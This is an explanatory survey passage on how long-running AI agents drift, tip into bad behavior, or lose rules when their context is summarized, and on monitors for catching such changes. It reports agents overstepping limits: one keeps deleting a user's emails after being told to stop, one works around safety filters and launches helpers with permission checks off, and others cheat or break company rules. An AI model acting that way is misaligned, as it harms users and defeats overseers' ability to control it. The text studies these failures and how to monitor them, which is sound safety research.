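### How far these numbers carry

Kaplanski is the only author, and all the dose measurements come from gpt-4o-mini, a small, old model. A partial repeat with gpt-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, found the same broad pattern: passages from other runs changed 38% of endings, while random words changed 18%. The repeat did not include the dose curve, the floor or the test of lasting departure. There is no reason to expect the 40-token or 400-token figures to hold for a current model.

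The loops also had no tools, files or goals. An agent with a task might recover faster because its results show that something is wrong. But it might recover more slowly if it has already acted on the inserted text, for example by deleting a file, since returning to the old topic doesn't restore the file. Some disturbances, such as replacing the model halfway through a deployment, can't be measured in tokens.

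The design applies to agents better than the numbers do. An experimenter could run an agent three times from one saved state, twice undisturbed and once with inserted text, and compare which files it changed or which rules it broke instead of clusters.

### A formula for tipping from good to bad

Kaplanski's disturbances come from outside the loop. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2025) derived a formula for when a model's output should tip from good to bad without an outside disturbance. They derived it for a single simplified attention head.

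Each word is a vector. The head averages the vectors of all the words so far, weighting each by the exponential of its dot product with the latest word. It then outputs the word whose vector has the largest dot product with that average. Take a prompt P, a good word G and a bad word B. After n good words, the average points in the direction of

e^(P·G) P + n e^(G·G) G

The good word keeps winning until B scores as high as G against this average, which happens at

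n* = e^(P·G − G·G) × (P·G − P·B) / (G·B − G·G)

The prompt favors good output (G), but each new good word adds a little pull toward bad output (B). Each good word already in the prompt reduces n*, the number of new good words before the output tips, by one. For example, if P·G and G·G are 1, P·B is 0.5 and G·B is 1.1, the output tips after about five good words. If P·G is 2 instead, it tips after about 41. In this model, the good output is metastable and the bad output is an attractor.

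All this requires G·B to be greater than G·G, meaning that the good word has a larger dot product with the bad word than with itself. That is possible only if the bad word's vector is longer, and nothing in the formula explains why bad words in particular should have longer vectors. Johnson and Huo call the formula exact, which is true of the simplified head. Their one worked example compares it with a simulation of the same head, and both give a tipping point of 10. That confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether real models behave this way.

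In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) later tested a revised formula on six real models with 124 to 410 million parameters. They report that it was right in 16 of 18 cases, mostly about whether the output turned bad immediately or only after some good text. Their p-value of 0.0007 is the probability of getting at least 16 right by tossing a coin. Always guessing "immediately" was right in 13 cases, and the formula's three-case lead over that guess could easily be luck.

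For larger models, the paper's evidence comes from another group's test, in which 53% of GPT-4o's 1,200 responses to risky prompts contained harmful content. This result is consistent with the formula, but also with almost any other explanation of why models sometimes give harmful answers.

A version with many layers followed in July. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) refer to the "massive over-simplifications" of the single head and report 19 correct cases out of 21, on models with up to 12 billion parameters. They also show that GPT-2 still tips into repetition when only its attention layers remain, which is good evidence that attention alone can cause a transition.

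The new prediction, however, is based on whether the model's activations in its second-to-last layer are closer to examples of good or bad output. By that layer, the model has mostly chosen its next word. A check like this might serve as an alarm, but it falls far short of forecasting the step at which a long run will go wrong.

### Committed minorities

A group of agents can also settle into a shared pattern, and the push needed to move it can be measured as a number of agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of usually 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two random agents each chose a letter, and they gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five rounds, and its prompt did not mention a group. The groups still settled on a single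 letter with all four models tested (three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

The researchers then took groups that had settled on one of two letters and added agents that always chose the other. The whole group switched if the share of these committed agents was above a critical level, and ended in a mixed state if it was below. That level ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, and one model's group switched without any committed agents.

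The five-round memory helps interpret that range. Suppose each agent copies what most of its last five partners did. When 25% of the group is committed, at least three of those five partners will be committed about 10% of the time, which is enough to start a shift. At 2%, this happens less than 0.01% of the time. A group that switches at 2% can't be following the majority, so its agents must have been ready to abandon the old letter after very little contrary evidence.

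Ashery and colleagues found a related asymmetry. Groups starting without a convention tended to prefer one letter of a pair, even when individual agents had no preference at first. Displacing the preferred letter took more committed agents than restoring it. The critical share measures how deep the old convention's basin is, and a group that switches by itself was never in an attractor.

Research on people gives no universal threshold either. Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical models with critical shares of 10–40% and laboratory experiments that support 25%. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that the critical share can be very small and depends on the size of the groups in which people meet.

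*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that social simulations with language models are still unreliable. This matters most when the agents stand in for people, and Ashery and colleagues say their agents do not. A greater concern for AI safety is that an agent has no reason to care which letter it uses, but training may give it strong reasons to keep a rule against deception. The share of bad actors needed to overturn such a rule could therefore be very different.

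The committed agents also never stopped pushing for the new convention, whereas Kaplanski's passage appeared only once. Removing the committed agents after the switch would test for hysteresis, meaning whether the group keeps the new convention without them. It probably would, because settled groups kept their letter indefinitely when nobody challenged it.

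## Gradual drift and sudden switches into unsafe behavior

A group that never abandons its convention is stable, whether the convention is a letter of the alphabet or a habit of lying to customers. Stability concerns whether a pattern survives a disturbance. Safety concerns whether the pattern breaks rules or causes harm. An agent can have either one without the other:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
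| Settled | o3-mini announces about 1,300 times that it will advance the simulation | An email agent keeps deleting messages after its user tells it to stop |
| Unsettled | Copies of OLMo move between physics, gene editing and the vampire squid | An agent sells its whole stock for $1, then cancels orders after one question |

The email agent belonged to Summer Yue, whose account the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. This worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software had to summarize the transcript, and it lost her instruction in the process. Yue told the agent three times in three minutes to stop, but it carried on, and its commands included a note to "keep looping until we clear everything old".

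Making that agent more resistant to change would have made things worse. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about any agent that holds firmly to a goal, since it may also resist correction.

### Goal drift in a simulated fund

The most developed experiments on this question measure goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing its assigned goal. These experiments usually apply pressure on purpose, whereas the models in *BioBlue* began maximizing one quantity without any.

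Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a fictional fund's portfolio. The system prompt assigned one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each stock served only one goal, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following.

Emails and news articles then pushed the agent toward the other goal. For example, an agent with the emissions goal might read that pension funds needed better returns. No message directly told it to change its goal, but once it had drifted, it received articles praising its new strategy. The runs lasted 30 simulated quarters.

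The main drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the agent's goal falls below the share in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two stronger models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every model.

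This score adds up all purchases since the start, so it is a poor measure of whether an agent recovers. An agent that bought the wrong stocks for ten quarters and only the right ones for the next twenty would still score about 0.33.

#### Was it the length?

In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue the other goal as a temporary step, then notice when to switch back. The temporary phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a wrong investment in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold. All the models drifted more after longer temporary phases.

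Arike and colleagues then tested the effect of length alone by replacing the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply on nearly every measure, so distance from the original instruction explains little of the effect. When they instead filled the phase with examples of the agent replying in nonsense, drift increased with the number of examples.

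They treat this as suggestive evidence that agents drift by copying their earlier behavior. It is weaker evidence about the agents' goals, because an agent that copies nonsense stops using its trading tools and gets the maximum score without adopting the other goal.

### Taking over a run that has already drifted

Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. Menon and colleagues repeated the 30-quarter test with a score based on the current portfolio, so an agent's score could return to zero. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models, all from 2025, showed almost no drift.

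The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters, and continue it for ten more. In a separate test, they let each model follow one goal for 15 quarters and then changed the system prompt to the opposite goal. These are the results for six of the configurations:

| Model | After taking over the drifted run | After the prompt changed |
|---|---|---|
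| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the assigned goal | Followed the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Followed the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually recognized the goal but pursued it poorly | Mostly followed the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Usually recognized the goal but pursued it poorly | Followed the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted further | Followed the new goal |
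| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Kept the old goal |

A model that never drifts in a fresh test can still continue the drift in an existing transcript when an operator installs it partway through a project. The history in this takeover test came from a single GPT-4o mini run, so a different run might change the ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also kept its old goal after the prompt changed. This resembles hysteresis, in that correcting a running agent's instructions would not necessarily correct its behavior. Fifteen steps of consistent behavior in the transcript can outweigh the new text.

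The agent's surroundings can also preserve old behavior. After taking over runs with a 32-quarter temporary phase, most models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but some of it may be a misunderstanding, because GPT-5-mini had a similar problem in the other takeover test until the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

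#### When drifting would be the better outcome

Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from the administration and the deaths of critical patients pushed the agents to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models stuck to the assigned goal, and when models took over from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

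A low drift score in this test means that the agent keeps using insurance to decide which patients are treated first. Most people would consider an agent that drifted here safer than one that didn't. Drift scores measure how closely an agent adheres to its goal, so a low score indicates safety only if the goal is safe.

### Rules that disappear from the summary

An agent can also lose an instruction in a single step, as Yue's did, when the software cuts the oldest text or replaces the transcript with a summary (called compaction). A rule that the user stated only once at the beginning is easy to lose either way.

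*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, where the goal is missing from later contexts, from binding drift, where the goal is still there but the agent has lost track of what it applies to. For example, an agent with binding drift might remember not to delete clients' emails but no longer know which addresses belong to clients, so repeating the rule would not help.

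*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) recreated the email case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but afterward it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the summaries kept the rule requiring permission. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%).

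Restating the rule after the summary lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions suggest that the summary did more than drop the rule. In one session, it changed a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails. The agent also received a message after the summary, but not before it, telling it to continue, and this may account for some of the deletions.

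#### The same request with and without the rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by sending the same forbidden request under two conditions, with the rule in view and after a summary. The nine rules included a ban on emailing anyone outside the company and a $100 spending limit. Chen ran 27 tests per condition on each of seven models.

No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one summary, the models broke it in 30% of tests, compared with 47% when they had never received it. Violation rates after the summary ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5. Violations rose most for company-specific rules, by 50 points. They rose by only 6 points for rules that the models tend to follow anyway because of their training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

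GLM-5.1's good result came from its summaries. It broke the company-specific rules in 7% of tests after reading its own summary, but in 53% after reading one by DeepSeek-V4. When Chen removed the rule from a GLM-5.1 summary, violations occurred in 60% of tests, and putting it back reduced them to 0%.

A return to 0% means that the agent broke the rule because it lacked a piece of information, not because it had entered a new attractor. Once it had the information, it obeyed again. However, this test covers only one request. An agent that has already broken the rule fifty times has a transcript full of violations, and the takeover experiments suggest that some models would copy them.

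#### How often rules disappear

The estimates depend heavily on the setting. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into transcripts of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Some of these transcripts were very artificial, though. The ones for ordinary chat combined an average of 128 unrelated conversations, which makes a single rule easy to overlook.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) found that 81% of instructions survived summarization in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped about 36% of instructions on how to work or what not to touch, which matter most for safety, but only 6% of those on what to build. An agent can often work out what it is building from its files, but a ban on touching a folder may exist only in the conversation.

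In Wang and colleagues' test, summaries of 10,000-token tool-use transcripts kept about 90% of the rules, and the share fell as the transcripts grew to 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same size, so those of longer transcripts had to leave out more.

The losses grow with repeated summaries. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth dropped 1.93, and the thirtieth dropped 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The GPT models needed 15 to 28 summaries per run at the lowest threshold, so the averages for later summaries may come mostly from models that drop more rules.

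In these runs, the cheating began before the first summary, so the lost rules did not start it. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead cause the rules to be lost, since an agent that is already cheating has little reason to write down the rule against it.

These averages also can't show whether behavior changes gradually. If a hundred runs each lose a rule at a different summary, the average number of surviving rules declines smoothly, even though each run changes in a single step. Researchers need to follow each run separately to tell drift from a sudden switch.

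### Rates from actual use

Testing a model with pressure or forbidden requests can reveal failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a rate from monitoring the model's use inside the company. In rare cases, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses by the model), it launched helper agents with permission checks turned off, always to finish the user's task.

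Even such a low rate adds up over a long run. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of a violation, 63% of runs with 10,000 completions would contain at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because the actual rate is below 0.01% and violations may cluster in some runs.

A rate per completion can't show whether session length itself makes a model less safe. Testing that would require separate rates for early and late completions in the same sessions. The rate per completion also doesn't show how often a model enters an unsafe regime, since a single bypassed permission check is not a lasting pattern. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception.

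The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. The June card for its predecessor, Anthropic's Mythos 5, reported that the older model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions". Neither description indicates whether such behavior becomes more common as a session gets longer.

### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift need not keep growing. They gave a model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation and compared the probabilities each assigned to the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities match and increases the more they differ.

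In one experiment, small open models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user made increasingly conflicting requests. In the other, the models played customers in simulated retail and airline conversations. The divergence fluctuated around a level instead of growing steadily. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6–12% and raised the average score given by a judging model from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

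To estimate where drift settles in the rewriting task, the researchers fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

Here D is the divergence. They interpret a negative b as a force pulling the model back toward an equilibrium at −a/b. With reminders, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version.

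A negative b is weak evidence that some force pulls a drifting model back. If D were random noise around a fixed average, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be about −1. For the 70B model, b was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. This counts against steady accumulation over the eight turns, but it gives no reason to infer such a force.

The fit for the 8B model with reminders is even stranger, because it describes a process that swings further from its supposed equilibrium each turn. With b at −2.44, the equation multiplies any distance from the equilibrium by −1.44 per turn, so a gap of 1 becomes 1.44 on the other side and then about 2.1 on the original side. This is most likely because eight turns are too few for a reliable estimate.

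The evidence that reminders help is stronger than the evidence that drift reaches an equilibrium, because it doesn't depend on this equation. Repeating the rule also reduced deletions in the email experiment, and Chen recorded no violations when the software restored the rule after every summary. Even if drift does level off, it can do so at an unsafe point, such as when an agent consistently breaks one rule in ten.

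### Is a switch to a bad persona one-way?

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a widely discussed forum post from 2023, argues that some switches are permanent. Waluigi is Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. According to the post, a chatbot's text fits several personas, including a helpful assistant and a bad character pretending to be helpful, and the model continues the text as a mixture of them.

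A rude character may be polite for a while, so no number of polite replies can rule it out. But a single rude reply rules out a truly polite character, because that character would always be polite. The post concludes from this that bad personas are attractors.

Under Bayes' rule, how fast the probability of a bad persona changes depends on how much more likely each act is under one persona than the other. Suppose the bad persona starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If a bad act is 100 times as likely under the bad persona as under the good one, a single bad act causes a sudden switch, raising the odds to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%. If each later good act is 0.9 times as likely under the bad persona as under the good one, twenty of them multiply the odds by 0.9^20, or about 0.12, and the probability falls to 11%. After 44 good acts, it is back to about 1%.

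These figures correspond to a bad persona that acts badly in about one step in ten and a good one that acts badly in one step in a thousand. If both acted badly a tenth as often, twenty good acts would lower the probability of the bad persona only from 50% to 45%. If the bad persona imitated the good one perfectly from then on, the probability would stay at 50%, because good acts would no longer distinguish the two. The bad persona would do no harm while imitating the good one, but it could stop imitating at any point.

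If the good persona could never act badly, the switch is also permanent, because one bad act raises the probability of the bad persona to 100%. Real assistants make mistakes, so a single bad act is seldom that conclusive.

A switch can be permanent without being likely. A reader's comment on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* describes two programs, one that writes only zeros and one that writes zeros and ones at random. A predictor starts by giving each program a probability of 50%. It then repeatedly writes a digit according to its own forecast and updates the programs' probabilities based on that digit. The first 1 it writes permanently rules out the zeros-only program, but no number of zeros completely rules out the random one.

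But the chance that a 1 ever appears is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which adds up to 1/2. The predictor therefore settles on the random program in half of runs, which matches the probability it initially gave that program. By the same reasoning, if a bad persona starts with a probability of 1%, an ideal predictor that reads only its own text will settle on that persona in at most 1% of runs, however long they last.

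Language models are not ideal predictors, and copying can make a pattern more likely than the evidence justifies. Agents also read text they didn't write, so a user or a web page can supply the bad act. So agents can still be pushed into a bad persona, but the argument removes the reason for thinking that every long run must eventually fall into one.

The takeover experiments partly test whether the switch is one-way. It was not for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, which returned to the assigned goal after 30 quarters of misaligned trades in the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B drifted further, but ten quarters are too few to tell whether they would have stayed off the assigned goal. Buying the wrong stocks is also much milder than revealing a hidden bad character. Trades alone can't show which persona a model is presenting, though researchers have begun to measure this in model activations.

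## Detecting a change of behavior before it does harm

A monitor is a program that reads what an agent produces and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Some monitors detect a failure after it has begun, and others are meant to warn beforehand. Early warning matters most for an agent with a command line or an email account, because it may take actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

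### Repeated text and repeated commands

The monitor that needs the least compute takes the agent's last few words, say ten, and counts how often the same sequence has occurred before. It would have caught Grok's weather report within a few broadcasts. It misses an agent that repeats an idea in new words.

Tool calls are easier to compare than prose. The detector in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reduces each call to a short fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments, then looks for matches among the last 20 calls. It catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. The developers added it after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. Their older step limits caught these loops much later.

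An agent can have good reason to repeat an identical call. A coding agent, for example, reruns its tests with the same command after every edit. *DeLoop* (2026) therefore counts a step as a repeat only if both the call and its result are the same. In one of its examples, an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so the second and third searches gave it no new information. A stuck agent would escape detection under this rule if its results contained the current time, because each result would look new.

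Neither rule would have caught Claude 3.5 Haiku in Vending-Bench, because its daily emails to the supplier were all worded differently. While o3-mini was stuck, it made no tool calls, so a monitor that read only tool calls would have had nothing to compare.

Some systems intervene when they detect a problem. In *RADAgent* (2026), which automates the analysis of genetic sequencing data, the software responds to a repeated call by forcing the model to write a summary. It did this 14 times in six sessions, and the loop ended in 12 of those 14 cases. With so few cases, the true success rate could be between about 57% and 98%.

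Text compression catches looser repetition. The program gzip replaces a repeated passage with a short pointer to the earlier copy. If a paragraph of 1,000 characters compresses to 500 bytes, ten different paragraphs of that length would take nearly 5,000 bytes, but ten copies of one paragraph would take about 600. A monitor can compress each hour's output and raise an alarm when the ratio of compressed to original size falls well below the agent's usual level. This should work for a template in which a few words change, like the one Gemini's radio station settled into. But gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, so it misses a passage that returns once a day, and a long table of prices can set off the same alarm as a fixation.

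### Change-point detection

A single odd day may mean nothing. Change-point detection tests whether a measurement has moved away from its usual level and stayed away. The standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the latest measurement and k is an allowance set somewhat above the normal level. The total S rises when x(t) is above k and falls toward 0 when x(t) is below k. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h.

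Andon Labs published no counts of the radio catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" for the days between January 6, when the phrase first appeared, and January 10. The table below fills the gap with assumed counts that triple each day, and uses k = 5 and h = 20.

| Date | Uses of the phrase | S |
|---|---|---|
| January 6 | 1 | 0 |
| January 7 | 3 (assumed) | 0 |
| January 8 | 9 (assumed) | 4 |
| January 9 | 27 (assumed) | 26, alarm |
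| January 10 | 80 | 101 |

The assumed counts hardly affect the result. The alarm would have come on January 10 if the phrase had vanished on all three of those days, and on January 8 if its use had grown by the same amount every day. All of these dates are at least four days before the count reached 229 on January 14.

A simple limit of 20 uses a day would have worked just as well here. CUSUM is more useful for small changes that last. If a phrase goes from 3 to 7 uses a day, it never reaches that limit, but it adds 2 to S every day and sets off the alarm on the eleventh day.

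Choosing which phrase to count is harder. Nobody had a reason to count "manifest" before the station started overusing it, and a monitor that counts every phrase has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm.

#### When there is no normal period

Choosing k and h requires knowing how the agent normally behaves. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), classic methods often assume that normal data follow a known or simple distribution, which is impractical for generated text. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that behavior at each step depends on what came before, so it may be right to monitor how the agent responds to its history.

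*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three models on tasks such as tracking budgets and warehouse stock over 100 turns. Every turn included a question with one right answer. When the models saw the full transcript, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even though the questions never got harder. A detector that learns what is normal from the first 20 turns of such a run will include the decline in its baseline.

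Signals that can be measured without knowing the right answer did not help. One of them, the similarity between several replies sampled at the same turn, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%. An operator who watched only for erratic replies would have seen the run become steadier. Şenol suggests that a model that has adopted a wrong picture of the situation can reason from it coherently and repeatedly.

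Şenol also prevented the collapse by giving the models a correct summary of the situation at every turn, and then made the questions harder partway through. The original CUSUM monitor, which did have access to the right answers, caught 6 of 18 changes in difficulty for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A version redesigned afterward caught 14 of 18 for Llama but also raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 dialogues without a change.

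One reason a change of behavior is hard to detect is that a single run contains little evidence. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a monitor checks its last 20 answers, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Şenol calculates that accuracy has to drop by about 24 points for the monitor to detect the change four times out of five. Pooling the answers of six runs reduces this to 10 points, because the detectable drop shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers. The actual detectors, which have to watch for a change at any turn, did worse in simulations. They needed a drop of about 50 points in a single run, 20 with six runs pooled and 10 with eighteen.

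Pooling suits a company that runs many copies of one agent and wants to know whether an update has made them all worse. It is of little use to the owner of one unusual agent, and it can hide a collapse in one run when the other runs are healthy.

A detector can correctly identify a change in behavior but do so too late to prevent harm. The detector in *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026) found drift in 79.2% of deliberately disturbed runs, on average 7.8 steps after the disturbance began. That delay is acceptable if a chatbot has only picked up a verbal habit, but an agent can delete every file in a folder within eight steps.

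### Early-warning signals from ecology and climate science

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that appear before a transition. The main one is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, as in the toy equation when h rose.

Slow recovery leaves traces that a monitor can measure without disturbing the system. Suppose a fraction a of any displacement remains after each step, and random noise with variance 1 is added at every step:

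x(t+1) = a·x(t) + ε(t)

The correlation between each value and the next, called lag-1 autocorrelation, then equals a. The variance V satisfies V = a²V + 1, which gives V = 1/(1 − a²). V is 1.2 at a = 0.4, 5.3 at a = 0.9 and 25 at a = 0.98. As the transition approaches, successive values become more alike and the fluctuations grow. A monitor can compute both quantities over a sliding window and raise an alarm if they keep rising.

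This works only if the current state is gradually losing stability. Before a sudden shock or a chance jump, *a* can stay at 0.4 until the last step, giving no warning. Both quantities can also rise when no tipping point is near, causing a false alarm. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* notes that this happens in linear systems if the noise changes over time. For an agent, a week of unusually varied requests might have the same effect.

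#### A test on beehives

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested these signals on real data from ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. Five were infested with parasitic mites and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes. Bee colonies were a reasonable test case because models of them predict a kind of collapse that slowing down should precede.

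The researchers measured how well each signal separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Signal | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. Watching for a fall in temperature worked slightly better. With only five hives in each group, guessing would typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7, so even the 0.66 could be luck. The data don't demonstrate a useful signal, but they are too few to rule out a modest one.

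Proverbio and colleagues also used simulations to find how much data it would take to get a reliable signal. One year of measurements wasn't enough at any sampling rate. In a much longer simulation, the signals became significant only after about 1,600 days, far longer than a beekeeper can wait.

#### Has anyone tried this on AI agents?

The closest test, *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), studied communities of GPT-4o agents that worked in simulated factories and died if they ran out of resources. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the population was 0.985 in ordinary communities and 0.993 in communities where half of the agents had instructions to reject benevolence. The communities with these instructions were also more likely to collapse.

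If the formula applied, even this tiny difference would roughly double the variance. However, Zhang and colleagues measured each population's distance from an average, and a population that grows steadily for weeks will have a high autocorrelation whether or not it recovers slowly from disturbances. They also compared finished runs under different instructions and did not try to predict which run would collapse.

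The idea that critical slowing down can give early warning of a transition comes from other fields. No published experiment appears to have tested its signals on a single long-running agent, or used them to forecast a transition in any group of agents.

Researchers could test this experimentally because an agent, unlike a beehive, can be copied. They could save a run every hundred steps, insert a small disturbance into some copies, and measure how many steps each takes to return to its usual behavior. Undisturbed copies would show how much behavior varies by chance, the stochastic floor that Kaplanski measured. If recovery took longer and longer before a fixation began, the theory would have some support. Researchers would still have to choose what to measure, because an embedding that barely changes as the fixation develops would not reveal the slower recovery.

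### Reading activations

Operators can also look for warning signs in the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable signal. Monitors that read a model's activations don't depend on what the model writes, but they require access to its internals, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

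The simplest of these monitors is a linear probe. It takes the activations at one layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights using examples labeled by people or another model. Duan and colleagues trained such probes on two reasoning models. The probes detected repetition loops already under way, distinguishing them from normal text with at least 99% accuracy.

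De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested whether probes can do more. They collected responses from three small open models, marked the token at which each repetition loop began, and compared probes with simpler monitors. They tuned the monitors so that about 5% of healthy responses would set off an alarm. The table shows, among the loops that each monitor caught, how often its first alarm came before the loop:

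| What the monitor reads | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random alarms) | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Only whether the response reached the length limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repetition in the recent text | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| The model's confidence in its recent tokens | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| Activations (linear probe) | 66% | 59% | 26% |

Every monitor in the table except the random alarms caught at least 93% of the loops. The length rule scored 0.999 out of 1 on the usual measure of accuracy for all three models, because every looping response ran until it hit the limit, but it could never give advance warning. A high accuracy figure is therefore nearly useless to an operator without the time of the alarm.

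The typical probe alarm came 172 tokens before the loop on Apertus and 137 tokens before it on Llama, which is about a paragraph. On Mistral, it came 108 tokens after the loop had begun. On kinds of prompts that the probes hadn't seen in training, the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. On two of the models, the loops usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may partly have been measuring length.

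De Negri and colleagues studied single responses of at most 4,096 tokens. Nobody knows whether a similar trace appears before a fixation that develops over weeks, and training a probe to detect such a trace would require many runs in which the start of the fixation is known.

#### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) finds this direction by instructing a model to show the trait in some responses and avoid it in others, then subtracting the average activations of the second group from those of the first. To monitor a model, the paper projects its current activations onto the vector, which gives a single number for how strongly the trait is present.

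The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the projection at the last token of a prompt predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the coming response. An operator could therefore stop a response before the model writes it. In a long run, the operator could also use the projection as x(t) in a CUSUM monitor, which would set off an alarm if the projection rose slowly over hundreds of steps, even if no single response looked unusual.

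A related measurement tracks how close a model is to its usual assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) followed three open models through long conversations. They tended to move away from the persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but stayed close to it when coding. This is some reassurance that coding agents keep their persona, but an agent may delete emails without permission while still acting as a helpful assistant trying to finish its task. In that case, this measurement would not detect the problem.

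*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports experiments in which a model represented the same trait differently depending on which persona it had adopted. A vector extracted from the ordinary assistant persona may therefore become less accurate as the model moves away from that persona, which is when an operator most needs it. Operators could extract vectors under several personas, but they can't list in advance every persona that a long run might produce.

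#### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. Other tools turn activations into ordinary language, so an operator can discover something nobody thought to look for.

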